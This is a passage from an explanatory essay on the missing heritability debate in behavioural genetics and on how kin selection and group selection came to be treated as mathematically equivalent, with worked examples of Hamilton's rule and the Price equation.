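When DNA testing became cheap, researchers could look for the genes behind the twin estimates. In a genome-wide association study, they test hundreds of thousands of common genetic variants, usually in a very large sample, to see which are associated with higher or lower values of a trait. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, puts heritability for common traits at 20 to 30 percent from such studies and 50 to 60 percent from twin studies. The gap is much wider for some traits, such as behavioral problems, for which The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives 6 percent from genome-wide studies and 58 percent from twin studies.

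Geneticists called the difference "missing heritability", and it revived the old dispute with DNA as new evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* describes the two main explanations. The difference might come from genetic variants too rare for the early studies to detect, as molecular geneticists long tended to assume. Or the twin studies might have been wrong, because environments had made identical twins more alike than their genes alone would have.

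Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, tested the first explanation. They used complete genomes from 347,630 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a database of British volunteers, and included about 40 million variants, some carried on only one in ten thousand chromosomes. Some pairs of unrelated people share slightly more DNA than others. If those pairs also have slightly more similar blood pressure, the strength of that link gives an estimate of its heritability.

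Across 34 traits, heritability estimated from whole genomes averaged 0.284, ranging from 0.075 for number of children to 0.709 for height. The team also estimated heritability in the older way, from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. On average, the whole-genome estimates were 88 percent as large as those from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. For 15 traits the researchers found no significant difference between the two methods, so the whole-genome estimates may already capture all of the heritability measured in relatives.

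However, the heritability estimated from relatives averaged only about a third of the variance, well below the usual figure from twin studies. Wainschtein and colleagues had found most of this lower heritability.

Geography also affected the estimates for education and intelligence. People whose ancestors lived in the same district tend to share genetic variants and may also share schools and jobs, so a variant can be correlated with longer schooling without affecting it. According to The Infinitesimal, the estimates for education and a short reasoning test were between 48 and 61 percent before any correction. Adjusting for ancestry lowered them to 40 to 43 percent, and adjusting for birthplace in increasingly fine detail lowered them to 32 to 34 percent. The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height. Nobody knows whether the finest correction removed all of the environmental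 influence, or whether it also removed some genetic influence.

### Evidence from inside families

Full siblings offer a way around this problem. They have the same ancestors, and each inherits one copy of each parental gene at random. They share half of their variable DNA on average, but most pairs share between about 43 and 57 percent. Suppose that pairs who share 45 percent have a correlation of 0.40 in some trait, and pairs who share 55 percent have a correlation of 0.45. The rise of 0.05 over a difference of 0.10 in shared DNA gives a heritability of 0.5. Growing up in the same home makes both kinds of pair more alike, so it does not affect the rise.

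Pairs of siblings differ only slightly in how much DNA they share, so researchers need huge samples. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, by Loïc Yengo and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind. The preprint reported heritabilities of 0.34 for starting to smoke, 0.18 for alcohol consumption, 0.43 for type 2 diabetes and 0.48 for "personality", which was measured by asking people whether they would rather talk or listen. Turkheimer objects that one such question does not measure personality, and that without it the study's evidence for heritable behavior would look much weaker. The study left out education and intelligence, the traits people argue about most.

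Smaller family studies have covered education. The table below compares three methods. The sibling figures for height and body mass index come from The Infinitesimal's *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?*. The Infinitesimal also gives the sibling figure for education, which is based on about 80,000 pairs. The other figures are from Wainschtein and colleagues.

| Trait | Relatives in UK Biobank | Whole genomes | DNA sharing between siblings |
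|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Body mass index | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The standard error of the sibling estimate for education is 0.095, so the true figure could be from zero to about 0.27. Even the top of that range is below the whole-genome estimate. A study in Mexico City estimated the figure at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.11. Although heritability cannot be negative, a noisy sample can produce a negative estimate when the true value is low.

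Another method tests individual genetic variants within families. The Infinitesimal reports a study of up to about 100,000 families in which the direct effects of common variants accounted for 7 percent of the variation in education and 2 percent of the variation in individual income. The researchers also compared each variant's effect within families with its apparent effect in the whole population. Influences other than direct genetic effects accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in the population estimates for height, 48 percent for education, 65 percent for intelligence and 72 percent for household income.

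Parents' genes may account for some of this by shaping the home. Each parent has two copies of a gene and passes on one, so the other copy cannot act inside the child's body. In 2018 Augustine Kong and colleagues added up the variants associated with education in Icelandic families. The variants that parents had not passed on still predicted their children's schooling, with an effect about 30 percent as large as that of the inherited variants. A parent who reads more because of a certain variant may read more to a child who did not inherit it. But geography and choice of partner can produce the same pattern. In later family data, inherited variants and those not passed on tend to have opposite effects on intelligence, household income and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which nobody has explained well. Taken literally, a variant that raises a child's test score when the child inherits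 it would lower the score when only the parent carries it.

The same problem affects polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, cite a score that predicts 14 percent of the variation in educational attainment. Some of that predictive power comes from differences between families. *Within and between family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* tested scores on 8,115 fraternal twins from Britain, the United States, Sweden and Germany, and attributed between 10 and 65 percent of their predictive power to environmental confounding. Family income and status accounted for between 29 and 100 percent of that confounding, and the researchers found no clear pattern across school systems or ages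 to explain the range.

*A genome-wide analysis of up to 1.14 million people identified 1,260 loci* (Dolan, 2026) reports that variants associated with the five main personality traits were still associated with those traits when researchers compared members of the same family. The identified variants explain only 5 to 10 percent of the differences in personality between people, according to *Part of Your Personality Is Encoded in Your Genes* (Hashemi, 2026).

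### Who is right about the numbers?

Both sides claimed the whole-genome study as a victory. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing* describes how hereditarian writers, including Emil Kirkegaard, pointed to the 88 percent. Their critics had asked for years where the missing genes were, and Wainschtein and colleagues had found most of them. Gusev pointed instead to how little genetic influence there had been to find.

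Gusev's case rests on three methods that gave nearly the same average, about 30 percent. The first two are the whole-genome method and the comparison of siblings by Yengo and colleagues. The third, which researchers applied to 14 traits in Iceland, compares people from different families after taking account of their parents' DNA. Twin studies of the same traits average 50 to 60 percent, so Gusev concludes that twin estimates are roughly double the true figure. The agreement among the three methods is impressive because they can go wrong in different ways. But the sets of traits they covered barely overlap, so the averages could match partly by luck.

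Hereditarians answer that UK Biobank's reasoning test was short and unreliable. Random errors in a test add variance that has nothing to do with genes, and researchers can correct for this by dividing by the test's reliability, which earlier studies put at 0.61:

0.33/0.61 ≈ 0.54

This is just inside the hereditarians' usual range of 50 to 80 percent. The correction is legitimate, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The estimates from relatives in UK Biobank are only about 60 percent as high as typical twin estimates, and they are also lower for white blood cell counts, which laboratories measure well. Blood counts are a difficulty for Gusev's side too. People might plausibly treat identical twins alike in ways that affect their schooling, but it is much harder to see how that would make their blood counts match.

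Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody has won, which is fair for the average trait, but the evidence on particular traits is more informative. For height, the sibling and whole-genome estimates of heritability are both above 70 percent, so twin studies cannot have exaggerated much. For education, several methods that allow for family background now point to a heritability far below the estimate of about 40 percent from comparing relatives. The data on intelligence are too limited to decide. The one study of DNA sharing between siblings gave 75 percent with a wide margin of error, while two family studies put the direct effect of common variants at 14 and 19 percent. Gusev reanalyzed both family studies with a method less prone to overestimation and got 11 to 12 percent. The family-study estimates, including Gusev's, leave out rare variants, so they are lower bounds.

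Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Sibling estimates for body mass index are higher than those from unrelated people, possibly because siblings share interactions between their genes and their home. Which estimate someone prefers depends on whether they count those interactions as genetic or want only the direct effects of genes. Even if everyone agreed on definitions, they would still need to find out how much identical twins' more similar environments add to their resemblance. The psychologist Jay Joseph thinks this problem is bad enough to discard the twin method altogether. In *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method* (2026), he quotes the biologist Lancelot Hogben's 1933 warning about assumptions hidden behind "an impressive façade of flawless algebra".

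Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, expects the field to settle on heritabilities for behavior of about half the old twin estimates. He also thinks it is misguided to look for the "true" heritability of a trait, because the number depends on how much genes and environments vary in a particular sample. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, develop the same point, arguing that heritability depends on how quickly new practices arise and spread through a society and on how much diversity of behavior it tolerates. If every school adopts a good way of teaching reading, for example, environments become more alike and the heritability of reading skill goes up, even though no child's genes have changed.

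### Did "both matter" settle it?

Almost everyone in the dispute now agrees that both genes and environments matter, which is a verdict against the extreme positions. The behaviorist John B. Watson boasted in the 1920s that he could train any healthy infant for any profession, whatever the child's talents or ancestry. Twin, adoption and DNA studies all count against this claim. Heritabilities well below 1 and the rise in Dutch test scores count equally against the view that upbringing makes no difference.

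The historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller thought the rest of the question was confused. In *The Mirage of a Space between Nature and Nurture* (2010), she argued that the dispute survives because people slide between traits and differences in traits, and between individuals and populations. The word "heritable" encourages this, since in everyday use it means passed from parent to child, and in genetics it refers to a share of variance. She suggested asking how malleable a trait is at a given stage of development. Her argument, like Lewontin's bricks and mortar example, shows that it makes no sense to ask how much of one person's intelligence comes from genes. Galton's claim about people of one rank in one country still makes sense because it is about differences, and researchers are still arguing over it with better data than he had.

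The philosopher James Tabery traced a different split in *Beyond Versus* (2014), between scientists who want to divide up variation and those who want to find the mechanisms by which genes and environments produce a trait. In the 1930s, Fisher treated interaction mainly as a statistical complication, while Hogben regarded it as a feature of development that biologists needed to explain. Jensen and Lewontin had much the same argument forty years later. Tabery thinks the two kinds of research can be combined, because differences in a mechanism produce the variation.

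Galton's question about individuals therefore turned out to be ill-posed, while his question about populations became one about variance, whose answer changes from one society to the next. Saying that both nature and nurture matter leaves out what parents and schools most often want to know, which is how a child would develop under conditions that nobody has tried yet. They cannot predict this from heritability, since even phenylketonuria looked like a purely genetic disease until doctors treated it by changing the diet.

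## How kin selection and group selection came to be called equivalent

In group selection, a trait can spread even if it disadvantages the individuals that have it. In kin selection, a trait spreads because it benefits relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. In the 1960s biologists treated these as rival explanations of why animals help one another, and most rejected group selection. By 2009 many held that the two were formally equivalent. The mathematics behind this change of view divides a statistical total into parts, as calculations of heritability do. Here the total is how much a population evolves in one generation.

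### The puzzle of altruism

Biologists call a behavior altruistic if it lowers an animal's own reproduction and raises another's, whatever the animal intends. In *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, Rubin (2024) describes similar traits in insects. Some members of insect colonies never reproduce. Other insects taste so bad that predators learn to avoid them, but a predator has to eat one to find out. These traits are puzzling because individuals that have them leave fewer offspring, so natural selection should remove them.

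Many mid-twentieth-century biologists hardly noticed the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, Konrad Lorenz and other field biologists routinely assumed that selection produces whatever is good for the species. In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made this assumption an explicit theory. He argued that animals judge how crowded they are from communal displays, such as the flights of starlings at dusk, and limit their breeding so that the population does not use up its food. Populations that fail to do this, in his view, starve and die out.

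But a bird that raises as many chicks as it can will leave more descendants than its restrained neighbors, and those descendants may take over long before the population runs out of food. John Maynard Smith made this point in 1964 with an imaginary population of mice living in haystacks. Selfish mice replaced altruistic ones in any haystack that contained both, so altruists survived only in haystacks without selfish mice. He concluded that group selection could work only under narrow conditions. His model favored that conclusion because it assumed that altruists always disappeared completely from mixed haystacks.

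In 1966 the American biologist George Williams added that most supposed benefits to the group have a simpler explanation. A herd of fast deer may escape predators better than a herd of slow ones, but each deer is fast because slower deer were eaten. After these criticisms most biologists regarded group selection as possible but too weak to matter.

They also had another explanation for altruism. Ronald Fisher had suggested in 1930 that when a predator spits out a bad-tasting caterpillar, the caterpillars that benefit are probably its brothers and sisters. In a passage quoted by Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, Fisher reasoned that protecting a sibling counts for only half as much as protecting the caterpillar itself, but that the whole brood gains. William Hamilton, a graduate student in London, turned this reasoning into a general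 rule. In a short letter of 1963, Hamilton supposed that a relative gains *k* times as much as the altruist loses. A gene for altruism can then spread if

*k* > 1/*r*

where *r* is the relatedness between the two. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. For first cousins, with a relatedness of ⅛, it must be more than eight times. If *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the altruist, then *k* = *b*/*c*, and the condition becomes the one biologists now call Hamilton's rule:

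*rb* > *c*

Hamilton (1964) proposed that selection favors behavior that increases an animal's *inclusive fitness*, which counts the animal's effects on its own reproduction and on its relatives' reproduction, with the effects on relatives multiplied by relatedness. He based relatedness on the chance that two animals have inherited copies of the same gene from a common ancestor. In a companion paper, he noted that a gene for a selfish trait may fail to spread, even though it helps its bearer, if it greatly harms its bearer's relatives.

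Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" in his 1964 paper, which presented it as an alternative to group selection.

### Price's equation

The argument that kin selection and group selection were equivalent began with George Price, who at 44 gave up an engineering job at IBM to study evolution. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, reports that Price moved to London in 1967 and had no professional experience in biology. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) announced "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general".

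The simplest version takes a few lines to derive. Suppose some individuals in a population have a gene variant for altruism and others do not. For each individual, let *p* be 1 if it has the variant and 0 if not, and let *w* be its fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. Assume each offspring has one parent and inherits its type unchanged. A bar over a letter marks the population average, so *p̄* is the proportion of altruists.

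An individual leaves *w* offspring, of which *wp* are altruists. The proportion of altruists in the next generation is therefore the average of *wp* divided by the average of *w*, and the change from one generation to the next is

Δ*p̄* = avg(*wp*)/*w̄* − *p̄*

Multiplying both sides by *w̄* gives

*w̄*Δ*p̄* = avg(*wp*) − *w̄p̄* = cov(*w*, *p*)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here it is positive if altruists leave more offspring on average than non-altruists, in which case altruism becomes more common.

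Two other geneticists, Alan Robertson and C. C. Li, had already found this version independently. Price's full equation has another term, for cases in which offspring differ from their parents:

*w̄*Δ*p̄* = cov(*w*, *p*) + avg(*w*Δ*p*)

where Δ*p* is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring. The extra term is zero in the example here. Frank calls the equation a tautology, since it follows from the definitions of fitness and change. It holds whatever makes some individuals leave more offspring than others, so it cannot identify the cause without further information.

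### Two ways to divide the change

Biologists can learn more by splitting the covariance into parts. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) describes the two usual ways to do this.

The kin selection method separates the effect of an individual's own altruism from the effect of its partners' altruism. Let *q* be the average value of *p* among the individuals that one individual interacts with. A statistician can then fit a formula for fitness:

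*w* = *a* − *cp* + *bq* + *e*

In this formula, *a* is a constant, *c* is the fitness an individual loses by being an altruist when its partners stay the same, and *b* is the fitness it gains from having altruistic partners. The last term, *e*, is whatever the formula fails to predict, and the method of fitting ensures that it is uncorrelated with *p*. Taking the covariance of each term with *p* gives

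cov(*w*, *p*) = −*c* var(*p*) + *b* cov(*q*, *p*)

The constant disappears because it does not vary, and the covariance of *p* with itself is its variance, var(*p*). Now let *r* = cov(*q*, *p*)/var(*p*). This is the proportion of altruists among altruists' partners minus the proportion among non-altruists' partners. The result is

*w̄*Δ*p̄* = (*rb* − *c*) var(*p*)

The variance is positive as long as the population contains both types, so altruism spreads exactly when *rb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with a broader meaning of relatedness, which here measures how much more often altruists have altruistic partners than non-altruists do, for whatever reason. Hamilton adopted a statistical definition of relatedness in 1970, after learning of Price's work.

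The group selection method compares groups with each other and then compares the members of each group. For each group, let *W* be the average fitness of its members and *P* the proportion of altruists. The definition of covariance applies inside a group as well, so

average of *wp* in the group = *WP* + cov(*w*, *p*) in the group

Averaging this over groups of equal size gives avg(*wp*) for the whole population. Subtracting *w̄p̄* from both sides leaves

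*w̄*Δ*p̄* = cov(*W*, *P*) + average of cov(*w*, *p*) within groups

The first term measures selection between groups, and is positive if groups with more altruists produce more offspring per member. The second measures selection within groups, and is negative if altruists produce fewer offspring than the other members of their group. Altruism spreads if the first term outweighs the second.

### Ten pairs, counted both ways

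A small population shows both methods at work. It uses the fitness values from an example in Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*. Every individual starts with a fitness of 3. An altruist gives its partner a benefit of 4 at a cost of 1 to itself. There are ten pairs:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Fitness of each altruist | Fitness of each non-altruist | Average fitness |
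|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two altruists | 4 | 3 − 1 + 4 = 6 | none | 6 |
| One of each | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4.5 |
| Two non-altruists | 4 | none | 3 | 3 |

Half of the 20 individuals are altruists, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Eight of the ten altruists have an altruistic partner, compared with two of the ten non-altruists, so relatedness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The kin selection method gives

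(0.6 × 4 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.35

For the group selection method, the average of *WP* over the ten pairs is (4 × 6 × 1 + 2 × 4.5 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 × 0)/10 = 2.85. The average fitness in the population is 4.5, so selection between groups is

2.85 − 4.5 × 0.5 = +0.60

Selection within groups occurs only in the two mixed pairs, because the members of the other pairs do not differ. In a mixed pair the average of *wp* is (2 × 1 + 7 × 0)/2 = 1, and the covariance is 1 − 4.5 × 0.5 = −1.25. Averaged over all ten pairs, this comes to

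2 × (−1.25)/10 = −0.25

The total is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, as before, so the equation gives a rise in the proportion of altruists of 0.35/4.5, or 7.8 percentage points. Counting the offspring directly gives the same rise, from 50 to 57.8 percent, because 52 of the population's 90 offspring are altruists.

### Why the answers must agree

The kin selection and group selection methods both divide the same total, the covariance between being an altruist and leaving offspring, into parts that add up to the whole. In the same way, one accountant might divide a company's sales by region and another by product. The kin selection method separates the effects of an individual's own behavior on its fitness from the effects of its partner's behavior. The group selection method separates fitness differences between pairs from those within pairs.

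The benefit of 4 therefore appears in different places in the two calculations. In the kin selection method, it favors altruism only to the extent that altruists receive it more often than non-altruists. In the group selection method, it makes pairs with altruists more productive, but it also widens the gap between the two members of a mixed pair, where the non-altruist gets the benefit and gives up nothing.

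Changing who pairs with whom changes both calculations together. Each population below is half altruists, with the same benefit and cost:

| Pairs of two altruists, mixed pairs, pairs of two non-altruists | *r* | (*rb* − *c*) × 0.25 | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 4 | 0.6 | +0.35 | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| 5, 6, 5 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| 5, 10, 5 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

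In the last row, partners are no more alike than they would be if paired at random. Pairs with altruists still produce more offspring, but so many altruists are in mixed pairs that altruism declines.

A little algebra gives the same answer for pairs of any kind. A fraction (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance lies between pairs, and the remaining (1 − *r*)/2 lies within them. Replacing a pair of non-altruists with a pair of altruists raises its average fitness by *b* − *c*, while an altruist in a mixed pair has *b* + *c* less than its partner. The two parts add up to

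[(*b* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/2 − (*b* + *c*)(1 − *r*)/2] var(*p*) = (*rb* − *c*) var(*p*)

Higher relatedness thus means more variation between groups and less within them. Frank showed in 1995 that the share of genetic variance between groups is a measure of relatedness. In the original ten pairs this share is 0.8 rather than 0.6, because it counts each individual as a member of its own group. An individual's relatedness is 1 to itself and 0.6 to its partner, which gives an average of 0.8.

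### How group selection came back

Price published the division into groups in 1972, and Hamilton used it in a 1975 paper on human social behavior. Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man* reports that Hamilton, in his personal notes, described Price's mathematics as simpler and more general than his own earlier derivations.

ProSocial World (2022), which favors group selection, argues that Hamilton had missed group selection earlier because his original theory directly calculated the result for the whole population. In the ten pairs, for example, the expression (*rb* − *c*) var(*p*) correctly gives 0.35 but does not show that altruists do worse than their partners in every mixed pair.

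Hamilton concluded in 1975 that altruism needs a positive statistical association between the genes of helpers and the genes of those they help, and that kinship is "just one way" to get it. Altruists might also recognize each other, or a gene for altruism might happen to make its carriers prefer the same habitat. In the passages that Frank quotes, Hamilton wanted to keep the terms flexible. He suggested speaking of group selection where there are obvious groups, and adding a word such as "kin" to explain why their members are alike.

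This view took time to spread. Dawkins (1979) still listed "Kin selection is a form of group selection" among twelve common misunderstandings of Hamilton's theory.

Meanwhile the American biologist David Sloan Wilson had proposed a kind of group that did not need to last for generations. In his 1975 model, a *trait group* is a set of individuals that affect one another's fitness with respect to one trait. An example is insect larvae that grow up in the same small pool and later fly off to mate with insects from other pools. Kramer and Meunier explain that this regular mixing can keep selfish types from taking over every group. The groups break up before selection within them has eliminated the altruists, and the more productive groups contribute more individuals to the next round. Maynard Smith's haystacks had lasted long enough for the altruists in mixed groups to vanish. Even with mixing,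 altruism still declines if the new groups form at random, as in the last row of the table.

Laboratory experiments also cast doubt on the claim that group selection must be weak. In 1976 Michael Wade reported on populations of flour beetles that he counted every 37 days. In one treatment he used the populations with the most adults to found new ones, and in another he used those with the fewest. The treatments diverged within three or four rounds and at times differed from the control populations by more than 200 percent. The control populations, where selection acted only among individuals, shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds.

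Wade showed that populations can respond quickly to selection between groups, even while selection within them is strong. Because he chose which populations reproduced, the experiment could not show how often such selection happens in nature. It also was not evidence against kin selection, since beetles from the same population were likely to be genetically alike.

### Which groups the result covers

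The two methods give the same total only under certain conditions, one of which is that groups do not overlap. In a long row of trees where each tree affects only the trees on either side of it, the second tree interacts with the first and third, and the third with the second and fourth, so no division of the row puts every tree in a group with all its neighbors and no others. The kin selection method still works, because it uses only the average type of each tree's neighbors. The group selection method does not work, because there are no separate groups to average over. Birch and Okasha consider kin selection arguably more general for this reason.

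The costs and benefits must also be the statistical averages in the fitted formula. These equal the actual payoffs in the ten pairs, but they can differ from them when, for example, help is worth more to another altruist. Some critics reject equivalence for this reason.

Another condition is that a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Groups are then settings that affect how well individuals reproduce. Biologists sometimes use "group fitness" to mean instead the number of new groups that a group produces. A honeybee colony reproduces in this sense when it sends out a swarm that founds another colony.

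Kramer and Meunier point out that these two kinds of fitness can give different results for the same population. Among the ten pairs, a pair of altruists leaves 12 offspring and a pair of non-altruists leaves 6. If the offspring of each pair stay together as one new group, every pair has produced one group. The altruistic pairs are then twice as fit as the non-altruistic pairs when fitness is measured in offspring, but equally fit when it is measured in new groups.

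The equivalence proof covers groups as settings in which individuals interact. Wynne-Edwards had a different process in mind, in which whole populations survive or die out. The proof therefore does not show that he was right about birds limiting their own breeding, nor does it answer Williams's objection that such restraint usually has a simpler explanation.

### A matter of convenience

When the conditions are met, no measurement of how a gene's frequency changes can favor one method over the other. Evidence that kin selection explains a behavior also doesn't count against group selection. This made the earlier contest between the two look like a mistake. In 2007 Laurent Lehmann and colleagues subtitled a paper on the subject "Two concepts but one process", and a year later Stuart West and colleagues wrote that the two are, at one level, "just different ways of doing the math".

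Fig wasps are a good example of what biologists thought they had been arguing about. Some wasps lay their eggs inside a fig, where their sons compete to mate with the females before those females leave. A mother gains little from extra sons if they mostly compete with one another, so she does better by having more daughters. Biologists disagreed over whether this surplus of daughters was due to group selection or to competition among relatives. Frank derived the proportion of sons that selection should favor:

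½ × (1 − genetic variance between groups/total genetic variance)

If two unrelated mothers share each fig, half the variance lies between figs, and the expected proportion of sons is one quarter. Without variation between figs, the proportion would be one half, so the formula seems to show that group selection is responsible for the difference. But the fraction of variance between figs is also the relatedness among the mothers in a fig, so the same result supports an explanation by kinship.

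Biologists could still have practical reasons for preferring one method. West and colleagues argued that kin selection models are usually easier to build and test, and that talk of group selection often causes confusion. Frank used group selection methods to study fig wasps early in his career. He gave them up because males may compete over one area, females over another, and mating may take place over a third, so no single set of groups fits all three. David Sloan Wilson and the ant biologist Edward O. Wilson preferred to compare selection within and between groups, and in 2007 they proposed rebuilding the theory of social behavior on that basis.

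Birch and Okasha suspect that the preference for kin selection is also partly due to the bad reputation group selection acquired in the 1960s, and they doubt that either method is inherently better. Many biologists concluded that researchers could use whichever method suited their problem. They no longer had to decide whether selection acted through relatives or through groups, because both descriptions accounted for the same births. Boyd (2019) describes a quiet period before the controversy revived around 2010.

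## Why the equivalence did not end the group selection dispute

The quiet period ended in 2010, when the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant biologist Edward O. Wilson published a paper in *Nature* about the evolution of insect colonies whose workers do not reproduce. They argued that their models were better than inclusive fitness theory, and wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The next year, the journal published a reply, signed by 137 researchers, that described inclusive fitness as "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". The economist Matthijs van Veelen quotes both remarks in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) to show how far apart the positions are.

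Edward Wilson had once firmly defended kin selection, but the biologist Richard Dawkins now called him "just wrong" about it. The philosopher Samir Okasha, who had signed the 2011 reply, discussed their quarrel in *Kin selection, group selection and altruism*, published by Oxford University Press in 2015. He pointed out that if kin selection and group selection are equivalent, Wilson and Dawkins were both wrong to treat them as rivals. But Okasha did not expect the equivalence to end the argument, because two methods can give the same total without describing its causes equally well.

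### The same total from different causes

Biologists want to know what makes a trait spread, but the equations they use describe statistical associations. One group can do better than another without any selection on groups. In Dawkins's example, grey squirrels outcompete red ones, but their success as a group is only a side effect of competition between individuals.

The ten pairs that illustrated the two methods can show the same thing. Suppose the trait is now poor eyesight, which costs its carrier one offspring and does nothing to the carrier's partner. In other words, the cost is still 1 but the benefit is 0. A pair of carriers has an average fitness of 2, a mixed pair 2.5 and a pair of non-carriers 3. Selection between groups is

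(4 × 2 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 × 0)/10 − 2.5 × 0.5 = −0.20

and selection within groups is −0.05, for a total of −0.25. The group selection method therefore attributes four-fifths of the change to differences between groups, although no individual affects any other. Pairs of carriers do badly only because each member sees badly. The kin selection method attributes the whole −0.25 to the cost that carriers bear, which is the right explanation here.

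Biologists who study group selection have another method, contextual analysis, which Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced in 1987. It fits a formula in which an individual's fitness depends on its own type, *p*, and on the proportion of carriers in its group, *P*:

*w* = *a* + *mp* + *nP*

The individual part of selection is *m* var(*p*), and the group part is *n* var(*P*). With poor eyesight, *m* is −1 and *n* is 0, so contextual analysis correctly finds no group effect.

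It goes wrong in a different case, which biologists call soft selection. Suppose every pair has enough food to raise exactly six offspring. Two partners of the same type raise three each, but in a mixed pair the carrier is more competitive and raises four to its partner's two. All the groups are equally productive, so most researchers say that there is no group selection. Contextual analysis nevertheless gives *n* = −2, because an individual does worse with a competitive partner. The table compares the two methods, using the same ten pairs each time:

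| Trait | Total | Between groups | Within groups | Group part (contextual) | Individual part (contextual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism with benefit 4 and cost 1 | +0.35 | +0.60 | −0.25 | +1.60 | −1.25 |
| Poor eyesight | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Competition for a fixed supply of food | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.50 |

The totals agree in every row, but the two methods never agree about how much of the total is due to groups. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) traces this to different assumptions about what an individual's trait does. In contextual analysis, the trait has the same effect on its carrier's fitness in any group. In the between-and-within method, it makes its carrier more or less successful than the other members of its group. The two formulas are

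*mp* + *nP* = *m*(*p* − *P*) + (*m* + *n*)*P*

The two sides' models are algebraically equivalent, so they fit any set of fitness measurements equally well. Researchers can choose between them only by experimenting on the animals to find out how the trait works.

Aggressive male water striders get more matings, but females leave patches of water where the males are too aggressive, which hurts every male there. Researchers who studied this in 2010 used contextual analysis, which is the right choice if an unaggressive male would get few matings whoever his neighbors were. If aggressive males instead take matings from the others on their patch, which *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* describes as perhaps more plausible, the between-and-within method fits better.

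Some biologists count soft selection as group selection because an individual's fitness depends on which group it belongs to, so part of this disagreement is about definitions. But whether male water striders gain at one another's expense is an empirical question.

### Three rules that are all correct

The claims about Hamilton's rule in the 2010 paper and the 2011 reply could be opposite partly because biologists define costs and benefits in different ways. Suppose altruism costs 1 and gives the partner 1, and two altruists paired together each gain an extra 1. In the ten pairs, each member of an altruistic pair now has a fitness of 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. In a mixed pair, the altruist has 2 and its partner has 4, and non-altruists paired together have 3 each.

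Relatedness is 0.6, as before, and altruists go from half the population to 36 of the 68 offspring. A critic might take the cost and benefit directly from the payoffs, ignoring the bonus. The rule would then wrongly predict that altruism will decline, because 0.6 × 1 is less than 1.

Defenders of the rule instead use the statistical averages from the fitted formula. The fit treats half of the bonus as a reduction in the altruist's own cost and the other half as extra benefit from its partner, which gives a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 1.5. Since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, the rule correctly predicts that altruism will spread. Birch and Okasha therefore distinguish a general version of Hamilton's rule, which is always true, from an approximate version that assumes weak selection and a special version that needs other restrictive assumptions.

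Van Veelen argues that being always true is not enough to recommend a rule, because many other rules are always true as well. He compares three. One is for traits that affect only their carrier, another is Hamilton's rule, and the third is a rule that David Queller proposed in 1985, which has a separate term for the bonus. Let *d* be the bonus and *r*′ the proportion of altruists whose partner is also an altruist, here 0.8. Fitting each rule to the ten pairs gives:

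| Rule for when the trait spreads | Fitted values | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social: 0 > *c* | *c* = −0.4 | 0 > −0.4 |
| Hamilton's: *rb* > *c* | *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 | 0.9 > 0.5 |
| Queller's: *rb* + *r*′*d* > *c* | *b* = 1, *d* = 1, *c* = 1 | 1.4 > 1 |

All three rules correctly predict that altruism will spread, each by a margin of 0.4. They are nested, since Queller's rule becomes Hamilton's when *d* is zero, and Hamilton's becomes the non-social rule when *b* is also zero.

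Biologists do not use the non-social rule for altruism, even though it gives the right direction of selection. Its "cost" of −0.4 combines what altruists lose by helping with what they gain from their partners, so it doesn't show why altruism spreads. Van Veelen's main argument is that the same objection applies to Hamilton's rule whenever there is a bonus. If relatedness stays at 0.6 while altruists increase from 10 to 90 percent of the population, the fitted cost in Hamilton's rule falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the fitted benefit rises from 1.4 to 1.6, even though the payoffs have not changed. In Queller's rule, the cost, benefit and bonus all stay at 1.

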